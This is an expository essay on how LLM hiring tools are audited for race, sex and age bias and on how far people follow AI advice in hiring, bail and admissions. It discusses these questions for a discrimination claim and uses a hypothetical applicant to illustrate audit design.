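Published audits have produced conflicting results. Before the University of Washington experiment, the same researchers tested software that converts text into numbers and ranks résumés by their similarity to a job description. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a strong preference for white names. According to HR Dive, the software never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Several later audits found the reverse.

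| Audit | What the models had to do | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by similarity to the job | White names in 85% of tests, women's names in 11% |
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | Score one résumé out of 100 | Women, by under half a point with GPT-3.5; Black men came last |
| Karvonen and Marks | Say yes or no to an interview | Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points, averaged over four instructions |
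| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Women, in 56.9% of choices |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score a Japanese résumé from 1 to 10 | Women, by 0.16 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men, by 0.98% to 2.82% |
| Roy and colleagues | Score one résumé out of 100, with and without names | Nobody, on average |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the models were given different tasks. A model could favor a woman for interview and still estimate a lower salary for her than for a man, perhaps because its training text reflects existing pay gaps. Keita and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may reconcile their result with Karvonen and Marks's, but they did not test this.

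Some of the variation in audit results is real. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found none. The difference most likely came from the prompts and files, given how easily Karvonen and Marks made gaps appear and disappear. Results also vary by industry. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was worst in healthcare.

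Newer models often favour groups that human recruiters have tended to disadvantage, and post-training may explain why. Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model, after it has learned from vast amounts of text, to make it follow instructions and behave acceptably. Several researchers suspect that this stage overcorrects for old prejudices, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests and doesn't cover every trait.

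Post-training seems to increase models' bias against older applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers varied one candidate's race and sex through the name and age through the graduation date. They ran every version twenty times, listing that candidate first in half of the runs. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten.

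The models also agreed with each other more after post-training. Bone and colleagues measured the share of applicants the models consistently rejected, which they call systemic exclusion. It rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and for the post-trained models it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's combination of race, sex and age. Much of the agreement seems legitimate, since the post-trained models were also better at picking the candidate who matched the job, but employers who used them would still tend to reject the same people.

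The inference of discrimination in *Mobley* is strongest if each employer decided independently. A hundred rejections are much less surprising if the employers' tools share preferences, lawful or not. They are then weaker evidence that any one tool discriminated, although a shared age penalty would do more harm than a penalty at a single firm.

### The direct effect, proxies and qualifications

A name swap leaves most of the résumé unchanged, so it can't detect a penalty on career breaks or on the neighbourhoods where a group tends to live. Yu and colleagues tried to measure such penalties separately with *PopResume*, a set of 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations. They generated the résumés from US population statistics, so that men and women differed in experience, education, name and home state roughly as they do in life. Models then scored each résumé out of 100.

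Their method splits the total effect of a trait in two. Write x₀ for a woman, x₁ for a man, Y for the score, and W for everything on the résumé that sex may influence. Then

E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)] = {E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]} + {E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))]}

where E means the average. The first bracket is the direct effect, or what would happen if the applicant became a man but the résumé stayed as it would be for a woman. The second is the indirect effect, which comes from the changes in the résumé itself. Yu and colleagues divide that again into a part that runs through education and experience and a part that runs through name and address.

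Suppose women's scores average 66 and men's average 70. If men with women's résumés would average 67, the direct effect of sex is 1 point and the indirect effect, through the résumé, is 3. Of those 3 points, 2 might come from experience and 1 from names and addresses. The effect of experience may depend on the name on the résumé, so the researchers calculate each part twice, once changing experience first and once changing names and addresses first, and average the results.

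The study tested four models on 30 set-ups, which combined five occupations, two traits and three résumé formats, for a total of 120 cases. In 53 of these, the score gap ran through both qualifications and proxies. In six, direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled out, so an audit that looks only at the total effect, as a New York bias audit does, would have found nothing wrong.

A direct effect also appeared in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé never stated the trait. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred it, but the models had only the page to go on, so something on it must have produced the effect. The first name is a probable candidate, because the researchers sorted variables with many values into broad groups before the calculation, and a name may carry more information than its group. "Direct" here therefore partly means "through something the analysis didn't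 capture", and an expert who uses the method in court should expect questions about that.

The legal labels also need care, because a protected trait's effect on the score through qualifications is defensible only if the employer proves that those qualifications matter for the job.

Testing real applications can reveal gaps that swapping names would miss. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs score about 10,000 real applications with names and locations removed, so changing the names could not have affected the scores. For each model, they calculated the share of each racial group that scored at or above the median, then divided the lowest share by the highest. The results ran from 0.64 to 0.81, and all but one were below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The researchers work for Eightfold, which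 applicants are suing in California, and were promoting the company's scoring model, for which they reported a ratio of 0.957. Their figures don't show how much of the gap came from real differences in experience.

### Whether anyone can swap a trait

Some scholars reject the idea behind all of these tests, that an auditor can detect discrimination by changing a person's race, holding everything else constant and measuring the effect. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that social practices and meanings make up the category of race, including where people live, which schools they attend and what others take their names to imply. Holding all of these constant would therefore leave little of race to vary. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an act and judges it. On this view, identifying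 discrimination takes an account of what the category is and a theory of what is fair, as well as a measurement.

Nadia's expert must decide how much of her CV to change. Changing only the name produces a CV for Claire Hughes, treasurer of a Bangladeshi women's association, who is herself an unusual applicant. If the expert changes the association too, someone must decide which charity is equivalent. If the expert also removes the career break, the firm will object that this gives the applicant more experience. Each choice depends on a view about which parts of Nadia's CV reflect her ethnicity or sex and which reflect her merits.

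A common reply is that auditors change the decider's perception of race, which an experimenter can control, rather than race itself. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) questions this reply because it still assumes that the effect of perceived race is the same thing as disparate treatment. But the reply is stronger for a language model than for a police officer or a recruiter, because the model receives only text and the expert knows exactly which words differ between two runs. If the rating falls by twelve points when only the name changes, the name caused the fall, however race is defined. Whether to call this an effect of ethnicity remains open, so the expert needs to test many names.

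Another reply is that courts have to ask the counterfactual question anyway. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) traces it to *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, where the court said the central question was whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race. *Comcast* and *Bostock* set much the same test. The essay expresses doubt that this is the right theory of discrimination, but a trial judge has to apply it.

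Yu and colleagues split the effect into routes, which allows for race working through schools, addresses and careers, but this may not meet the objection. A second Phenomenal World essay points out that such methods still start by switching race from one value to another, and then keep only the effects along paths someone has judged fair. Yu and colleagues accept that this judgement is normative and could differ between countries or industries.

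The objection weakens an audit that finds no difference more than one that finds a gap. An employer can't explain away a twelve-point penalty on Bangladeshi names by saying that ethnicity is a complicated social category. But an employer that changes only the names, finds no difference and concludes that its tool has no ethnic bias has assumed that ethnicity appears on a CV only in the name. The expert should therefore list which signals the test changed and which it kept, with reasons, and leave the court to decide whether a signal such as a career break should be changed.

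## Testing whether a protected trait changes the model's summary

Nadia's rating is a number, so an expert can subtract the rating for one version of her CV from the rating for another. The summary is text, and its wording may change from run to run even if the CV stays the same. The expert has to decide which differences could affect a recruiter, and then whether Nadia's ethnicity or sex caused them.

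### What the reader of a summary can't see

A recruiter who reads only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM summaries of long interviews in which Americans told their life stories. One man described early success at school and then an addiction connected to his family. An LLM left out his success at school and wrote that his whole life had revolved around addiction. To catch such omissions, the study's raters read whole interviews before judging the summaries.

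Paul only skimmed Nadia's CV. If the summary had left out her years as a treasurer, he might never have known about them, and he couldn't have told a court that the omission influenced him.

Automatic tools for comparing texts don't fully solve this. They usually measure how many words two texts share or how close their overall meaning is, and a summary can score well on both while missing an important fact. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), a study of summaries of medical research, instead counted how often a model kept, dropped or invented information about each age group. An expert can do the same with the facts in a CV.

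### How to audit a summary

The expert should first list the facts in the CV that matter for the job, preferably agreeing the list with the other side before anyone reads the test summaries. The model then summarises the CV many times under each name.

Next, the expert separates factual statements, such as "nine years in payroll", which can be checked against the CV, from evaluative ones, such as "may need support in a leadership role". The expert counts how often each listed fact appears and checks whether the model invented any. For the evaluative statements, readers who don't know which name the model was given can mark whether each summary praises the applicant or casts doubt on her.

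Software can score thousands of summaries, but it may be biased itself. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested three programs that score how positive a text is. He ran them on pairs of care records that differed only in the person's sex, and discarded one because it scored the men's and women's versions differently. The other two programs' scores for the summaries were barely correlated (0.09), so he relied on counts of words and themes to interpret the results.

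A model may also repeat words from the file. Keita and colleagues had models write short hiring recommendations, and those for women contained more adjectives describing warmth and fewer describing assertiveness. Most of that difference came from words the researchers had added to the résumés, such as "empathetic" for women, and changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect. They checked this by deleting the added words from both recommendations in a pair. Deleting only the words added to each candidate's own résumé would have created a false gap. For example, they had added "strong" only to men's résumés, so it would have disappeared from the men's recommendations and stayed in the women's.

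As in a test of scores, the expert also needs a noise baseline and several names from each group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of LLMs that sort emergency patients by urgency, replaced "Keisha", for example, with "Aaliyah", another Black woman's name, to see whether the particular name mattered.

Suppose the expert generates 300 summaries of Nadia's CV and gets these invented results:

| Feature of the summary | Nadia Rahman, 100 runs | Ten other Bangladeshi women's names, 10 runs each | Ten English women's names, 10 runs each |
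|---|---|---|---|
| Includes nine years in payroll | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Includes the treasurer's post | 54 | 57 | 83 |
| Casts doubt on her leadership | 41 | 38 | 12 |

The payroll experience appears in almost every summary, so checking only that most obvious fact would reveal no problem. But under Bangladeshi names, the summaries omit the treasurer's post more often and express doubt about her leadership about three times as often. If the middle column had matched the English names, the penalty would be specific to Nadia's own name. If all three columns had matched, Paul would have read a summary that was unfavourable by chance, and her ethnicity would not have caused it.

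### Omissions in care records

Rickman's study is the clearest evidence that a model can describe one sex's needs less fully than the other's. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care from a London council and used Llama 3 to change the sex in a copy of each. He excluded records that would not make sense after the change, such as those about mastectomies, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then summarised both versions under six different length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

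Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women in words or themes, but those from Google's Gemma did. Gemma used 15,065 terms about physical health for the men and 14,391 for the women, although the original records used them equally for both. It described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once. In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma also tended to open women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes...") rather than the person.

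The model could produce a difference like this by leaving out a woman's illness or by inventing one for a man. Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where the model had invented one, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, so omission explains most of the gap.

The expert has to know what the decision depends on before deciding which version of a summary is worse for the applicant. A negative summary may hurt someone applying for a job but help someone applying for care, because a council gives care to people with greater needs. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative, and an auditor could easily misread this as bias against men.

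The study is less useful to an individual claimant. Rickman left the models' randomness switched on and did not repeat the same version at the same settings. The average over hundreds of records is credible, and he found a similar pattern in about 400 artificial case notes, but a second run might have left out the man's delirium too. He also notes that a single harmful sentence can matter without being statistically significant. BART, an older model, wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a gap that chance could explain. If the woman's care manager had acted on that sentence, her lawyer would need repeated runs of her own record.

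### Résumé summaries that differ without favouring a group

Research on hiring has mostly found differences that don't consistently favour one group. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise résumés under Black and white men's and women's names, and in some versions added awards and clubs to match the names. The models wrote each summary five times, and the researchers compared the versions on length, ease of reading, positivity, subjectivity and how favourably the text presented the person. Up to 20% of the statistical tests showed a difference by race, compared with 3% by sex. Results varied by model, and Cohere's Command-R showed almost no difference.

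They conclude that in the worst case about 20% of candidates would get a less favourable description. That doesn't follow, because the 20% is a share of tests, not of candidates, and it includes differences in either direction. Some differences may also be legitimate, since an accurate summary may mention an added club.

Seshadri and colleagues also had six recruitment professionals choose between 200 pairs of summaries. Most had preferences, such as for summaries that gave figures for the candidate's achievements, and the researchers' measures detected the differences within these pairs. But the researchers had written the pairs to differ in things like figures and individual credit, not in the name on the résumé, so the exercise doesn't show that recruiters would react to the differences by race. The researchers swapped names within the same group only in a separate test of software that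 ranks résumés, where it changed the rankings about as much as swapping names between groups.

*Bias in the Tails* reports the largest experiment of this kind. Nghiem and colleagues built 1,073 artificial résumés, matched each with three real job advertisements, and gave every résumé eight names, one for each combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups. Four models released in 2024 wrote 982,656 summaries, two for each combination of name, résumé and advertisement. The researchers told the models to call everyone "the applicant", so the names almost never appeared in the summaries.

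The first three sentences had to be factual. A fact-checking program rated most of them as supported by the résumés. The kind of work they emphasised shifted by less than two percentage points between groups. One of the researchers read 50 sentences that the program had marked as doubtful and found invented facts in only three.

These checks test accuracy better than completeness. A sentence that leaves out an applicant's best achievement is still accurate, so it would pass. Changing the name also reduced word overlap at least as much in the third factual sentence as in the closing, evaluative one. The reductions were small, but they suggest that the models may sometimes have picked different facts.

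The researchers measured the closing sentence's "agency", or how far it presented the applicant as someone who takes initiative. They compared the two runs under the same name and set a threshold at the size of difference that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. They then counted how often the difference between two names exceeded that threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the rate was at most 5.3%, so changing the name added almost nothing to the ordinary variation between runs. With Gemma, it reached 9.7% for the most sensitive combination of groups, 4.7 points above the 5% baseline. Llama reached 8.8% and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 7.5%. Large shifts went in both directions about equally often.

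### The simulated hiring decision

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether this wording mattered by having two models act as the hiring manager and score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models read the résumé, the closing sentence alone, or the whole summary. The table uses summaries written by Gemma and gives the share of applicants whose highest and lowest scores under the eight names differed by at least two points.

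| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Closing sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Scores based on the closing sentence alone were much less stable than scores based on the résumé, but scores based on the whole summary were hardly less stable. This is mildly reassuring for employers whose recruiters read the whole summary. But among the tenth of applicants whose closing sentences varied most in agency, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, 15.2% had a gap of two points or more on the whole summary, compared with 7.2% on the résumé. For these applicants, the last sentence seems to have affected how the judge read the facts before it, and Nadia's summary also ended with its only criticism.

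LLM judges that read the résumés with names on them slightly favoured some groups. GPT-4o-mini gave Black and Hispanic women an average of 5.66 and white men about 5.5. When it read whole summaries instead, the group averages were within 0.02 of each other. The summaries removed a small group bias, but some individuals' scores still depended on which version of the summary they got.

Much of this variation also occurs when the name stays the same. Among the sets of eight summaries with an extreme shift in wording between different names, 72% to 88% also had one between two runs under the same name. The remaining 12% to 28% probably overstates the separate effect of the name, because eight names make 28 different-name pairs but only eight same-name pairs, which leaves more chances for an extreme shift between names. The scores in the simulation also include this noise. As an inexpensive safeguard,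 employers can run each summary twice and have a person check the file if the two disagree, without needing to know the applicant's ethnicity.

### When a name changes one result but no group loses

The researchers call this pattern *symmetric instability*. The same person gets a different description under a different name, but no group does better or worse on average. They argue that it violates *counterfactual fairness*, which Rickman also uses as his standard. In simplified form, a model is counterfactually fair to a person if, for every possible output y,

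P(output = y under trait a) = P(output = y under trait a′)

where a is the person's actual trait, a′ is another one, and the rest of the file stays the same. Both sides are probabilities. A model that doubted Nadia's leadership in 12% of runs under every name would meet this standard, even if Paul happened to see one of those runs. A model that did so in 41% of runs under Bangladeshi names and 12% under English ones would not.

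If the model's summaries are equally unstable under every name, that instability supports neither an individual nor a group claim. Discrimination law doesn't generally forbid arbitrary decisions, and an employer that chose interviewees by lot would not be treating anyone worse because of ethnicity.

Because *Bostock* protects individuals, Nadia could have a claim if Bangladeshi names make the summary of her own CV less favourable, even if they improve other people's. But *Bias in the Tails* doesn't by itself show that ethnicity causes the shifts. Nghiem and colleagues gave each résumé one name per group, so they couldn't compare two names from the same group. They found fewer extreme shifts between names of the same race and inferred that the demographic contrast mattered. But within each race, the man's and woman's names shared a surname, so swapping them changed only the first name, while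 swaps between races changed both.

If tests with many full names showed that ethnicity changed the model's summary of a claimant's own file, she would still have to prove a discriminatory motive in the United States. In Britain, she could use the result to help shift the burden of proof.

A group claim normally fails when the instability is symmetric, because no group is at a disadvantage. *Teal* doesn't help the claimant, since the written test in that case did exclude Black candidates disproportionately. The researchers accept that symmetric instability doesn't trigger disparate-impact tests.

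Equal averages could still hide harm to a group if one group's scores vary more than another's. Some names, often Hispanic and Asian ones, had somewhat more extreme shifts than others. Suppose recruiters' ratings of two groups both average 65, but with standard deviations of 5 and 8. If the firm interviews everyone above 60, it will interview about 84% of the first group and 73% of the second. If the cut-off is 70, it will interview about 16% of the first group and 27% of the second. Nghiem and colleagues found no group that consistently received the highest or lowest scores, so this harm is only a possibility. But an expert who finds equal averages should still compare the groups at the firm's own cut-off.

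### What a test with human readers would need

Both judges in the simulation were language models. A recruiter may ignore wording that changes a model's score by two points, or may react to wording that doesn't affect the score. The researchers left out human readers because they thought only people with hiring experience could give meaningful answers.

A useful test would recruit people who screen applicants for a living and show them the job advertisement and a copy of the firm's screen display. Each would see only one version of an applicant, since anyone shown both would guess the test's purpose. The test should record whether they would interview the applicant, because preferring one summary to the other doesn't show that either would change a decision.

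The experiment should also vary the summary and the name on the CV separately. Some recruiters would see Nadia's name with the summary the model wrote for Claire Hughes, and others the reverse. Otherwise, the experimenter couldn't tell whether recruiters reacted to the summary or the name. Some pairs of summaries should come from two runs under the same name, to measure how much ordinary variation in wording affects decisions.

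An experiment of manageable size can detect a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the interview rate from 50% to 40%, the experimenter needs about 390 decisions on each version. Forty recruiters who each judged twenty different applicants would provide 800 decisions, but the experiment would need somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Detecting a fall of two or three points would take many thousands of decisions. The applicants should include ordinary cases as well as those whose summaries differ most in wording, or the result will exaggerate how often a summary changes a decision.

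## What experiments show about people following AI advice

Most experiments have tested how people respond to scores and recommendations, not summaries. People followed biased advice nearly every time in some experiments, while in others it hardly changed their decisions. To apply any of this research to Paul, a court has to know how closely his working conditions resemble those in the experiment.

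The quantity of interest is the *reliance effect*, which is how much a favourable model output, compared with an unfavourable one, changes the chance of a favourable decision on the same file. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, define it under the name "algorithmic sensitivity". In simplified form:

reliance effect = P(yes after a favourable output) − P(yes after an unfavourable output)

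Both probabilities are for the same set of applicants. If reviewers accept 40% of them after seeing the better score and 30% after seeing the worse one, the effect is 10 percentage points. The definition doesn't require knowing the right decision, so it suits hiring, where people can reasonably disagree about who deserves an interview.

The reliance effect differs from the rate of agreement, since Paul may agree with a rating for his own reasons.

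### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Psychologists described it in the 1990s while studying computer aids for pilots. People using these aids missed problems the aids failed to flag, and sometimes followed wrong prompts that their other instruments contradicted. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them.

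Other researchers, however, found that people who have watched an algorithm make a mistake may ignore it afterwards, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. So a court cannot assume either that a person who sees a rating will defer to it or that they will think for themselves.

### Biased recommendations in a simulated hiring task

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how racially biased AI advice affects hiring choices, a University of Washington experiment. The analysis covers 1,526 decisions by 528 people, recruited online and paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes.

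For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read a short description and five men's résumés and choose three men to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled race. Other people had already rated these four men's work histories as about equally good. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In every trial they kept, the participant had therefore chosen two men from one racial group and one from the other.

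The researchers prepared the "AI" recommendations themselves. There were six conditions: no advice, neutral advice, and four kinds of biased advice, which were either moderate or severe and either fitted American stereotypes about race and status or went against them. Severe advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderate advice favoured either white candidates or the other group about three-quarters of the time, matching the rate at which real résumé-ranking models had favoured white candidates in an earlier test. Every participant started without advice, then saw neutral, moderate and severe advice in random order.

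The table gives the estimated chance that a participant favoured the white candidates. It groups the severe conditions by whom the AI recommended.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate, mostly for white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate, mostly for the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe, only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
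| Severe, only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants chose the groups at similar rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Their choices differed measurably from the AI's only when the bias was severe, and even then they moved most of the way toward the AI's.

The 90% figure is the share of decisions that favoured the recommended group by two men to one, not the chance that a given man got an interview. That chance can be worked out from the design. Participants chose three of the four qualified men, so each man had a 75% chance if neither group was favoured. For high-status jobs, a man's chance was about 95% if the severe advice favoured his group and about 55% if it favoured the other. This reliance effect of 40 points is still very large.

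Thinking the advice was poor did little to stop participants from following it. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the chance of favouring white candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white men. Hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, and scores on tests of conscious and unconscious racial beliefs did not predict who would resist the advice. These results come from an exploratory analysis, which is better at suggesting explanations than confirming them.

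The experiment is better evidence of what can happen than of what recruiters do. No real model gave the advice, the participants risked nothing by following it, and most reported little or no hiring experience. The candidates were designed to be equally good, so the advice worked as a tie-breaker and might have less influence when one applicant is clearly stronger. But a recruiter with two hundred applications faces many near-ties, and four minutes for five résumés is not unusually rushed for a first screening.

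### Professionals with money at stake

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, avoided some of these weaknesses. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and based part of the participants' pay on whom they chose. In the hiring version, participants earned more if the applicant they picked had done well in an earlier adding task.

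Each professional chose between twelve pairs of applicants, knowing each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

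The professionals followed the advice weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They followed the discriminatory generic model as much as the fair one. Yet the advice visibly changed which sex they favoured. Without AI they favoured women, with the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with the generic model they favoured men.

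Even weak reliance on a biased tool can therefore lead to discrimination, because the tool's bias points the same way every time while people's own preferences partly cancel out. This matters for a group claim against a large employer, but a five-point shift in Nadia's odds would make it unlikely that the rating decided her own case.

### A judge with and without a risk score

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate whether they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second set of rules turns the estimates into a recommendation. The formula is far simpler than an LLM, and it does not use race or sex.

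In the trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated the recommendation in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit, which made the two groups of cases comparable. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record. In the first 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

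*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same trial, breaks down that average. The first row below is the paper's comparison, and the others follow from its case counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
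| Cash bail, where it recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them, and with 75.5% when given the assessment. The assessment therefore raised agreement by an estimated 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Someone who looked only at the cases in which the judge had the assessment might have concluded that the formula was deciding most of them.

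The formula still influenced the judge, who demanded cash somewhat more often when it advised cash and somewhat less often when it did not. These changes cancelled out in the overall bail rate. Hiring software can likewise change which applicants get interviews without changing the proportion interviewed. An employer would therefore be wrong to cite a constant interview rate before and after it bought the software as proof that the software had no effect.

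Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. If that is right, a formula that does not use sex widened a gap between how men and women were treated, because of how the judge responded to it. A counterfactual audit of the formula could not have detected this. But only about a fifth of the people in the trial were women, and the data covered only the first 12 of its 30 months.

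Other research on judges is mostly consistent with this trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on decisions. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but the scores' influence faded over the years. However, a combined analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk tools reduced imprisonment, though more than half of them had a serious risk of bias.

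The review argues that such findings should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. That seems fair for judges, who give reasons in public and hear from lawyers on both sides. The findings are less reassuring about recruiters, who usually do neither.

### Admissions officers who saw one of two scores

Trials like the one in Dane County vary whether people see any advice. *Better Together* (2025) did the same by randomly assigning job applicants to recruiters who received a report on each applicant's AI interview or to recruiters who did not. This design measures the overall effect of providing the tool, but a claimant needs to know the narrower effect of an unfavourable output compared with a favourable one.

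Lee and colleagues tested that during a real admissions cycle at a selective American university. Because it would be wrong to give some applicants deliberately low scores, they trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different past data and showed admissions officers the 1-to-10 score from one of them, chosen at random. The two models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average.

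The better score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance alone could produce. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but apparently because the officers and the models valued the same things. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off.

The finding is less conclusive than it looks, because the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, which would improve an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter. The trial therefore rules out an effect close to the 40 points in the hiring simulation, but not one large enough to matter to some rejected applicants.

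### When people correct the advice or add to its bias

Human review sometimes removes part of a tool's bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, as they filled 58,765 jobs between 2023 and 2025. For each job, a recommender system (not a generative LLM) listed a hundred candidates. Recruiters could use the list, ignore it, or use it and then search for more candidates. The screen hid candidates' names, photos and sex.

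Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so that 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the system's top candidates, 0.79 for the candidates recruiters contacted from its list, and 0.88 for those the same recruiters found afterwards by searching. The recruiters evidently did not copy the list, but it still seems to have lowered the ratio.

The recruiters could not see anyone's sex, so deliberate balancing is an unlikely explanation unless they guessed sex from the CV. Perhaps they gave weight to things the system ignored. They chose when to use the list, so the comparison with jobs where they skipped it (0.81) is weak evidence of the list's effect.

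Child welfare workers have also corrected algorithms. Lee and colleagues cite a study of staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. In another study, hotline workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

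Letting people override advice can also widen disparities. When Kentucky introduced a recommended default for bail, judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A Black defendant there might have a strong discrimination complaint even if the algorithm did no harm. Similarly, a firm's records could show that its recruiters went against good ratings mainly when the applicant had a foreign name. That would count against the second link but support an ordinary discrimination claim about the recruiters.

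People may also follow advice selectively, when it suits what they already think. In a Dutch experiment, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants followed a negative prediction about a person more readily when it matched a stereotype of that person's ethnic group, a pattern they called *selective adherence*. The effect was no stronger when the prediction came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the test with civil servants. The researchers suspected that civil servants had become more alert after a recent scandal in the Netherlands, in which an algorithm wrongly flagged families, many of them with foreign backgrounds, for benefit fraud. In a separate experiment, Dutch police officers trusted recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement and discounted those that did not.

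The hiring experiments only partly support this idea. In the Commission's study, professionals who preferred one sex or nationality tended to choose accordingly, but no more strongly with AI advice than without it. In the Washington experiment, participants who thought the recommendations unimportant changed their decisions by only 4 points on average when severely biased advice matched a stereotype, and by 49 points when it went against one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped advice was easier to recognise as biased.

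Selective adherence would complicate Nadia's proof. If Paul already doubted that mothers make good managers, the remark that she "may need support in a leadership role" would have persuaded him more easily than someone without that doubt. His bias and the model's would then both be causes of the rejection, and under *Bostock* the presence of one does not stop the other from counting as a cause.

### Explanations, warnings and training

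There is little evidence that understanding a tool's limits, or being warned about them, keeps people from relying on it too much. Employers often say that their recruiters understand these limits, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Loomis* when it required written warnings with every risk score.

The professionals in the Commission's study followed the discriminatory model as much as the fair one, even though they had a warning and the screen showed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the grade, including a penalty for being a woman. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that in follow-up discussions, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Recruiters may reasonably think their firm wants them to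 use a tool it chose.

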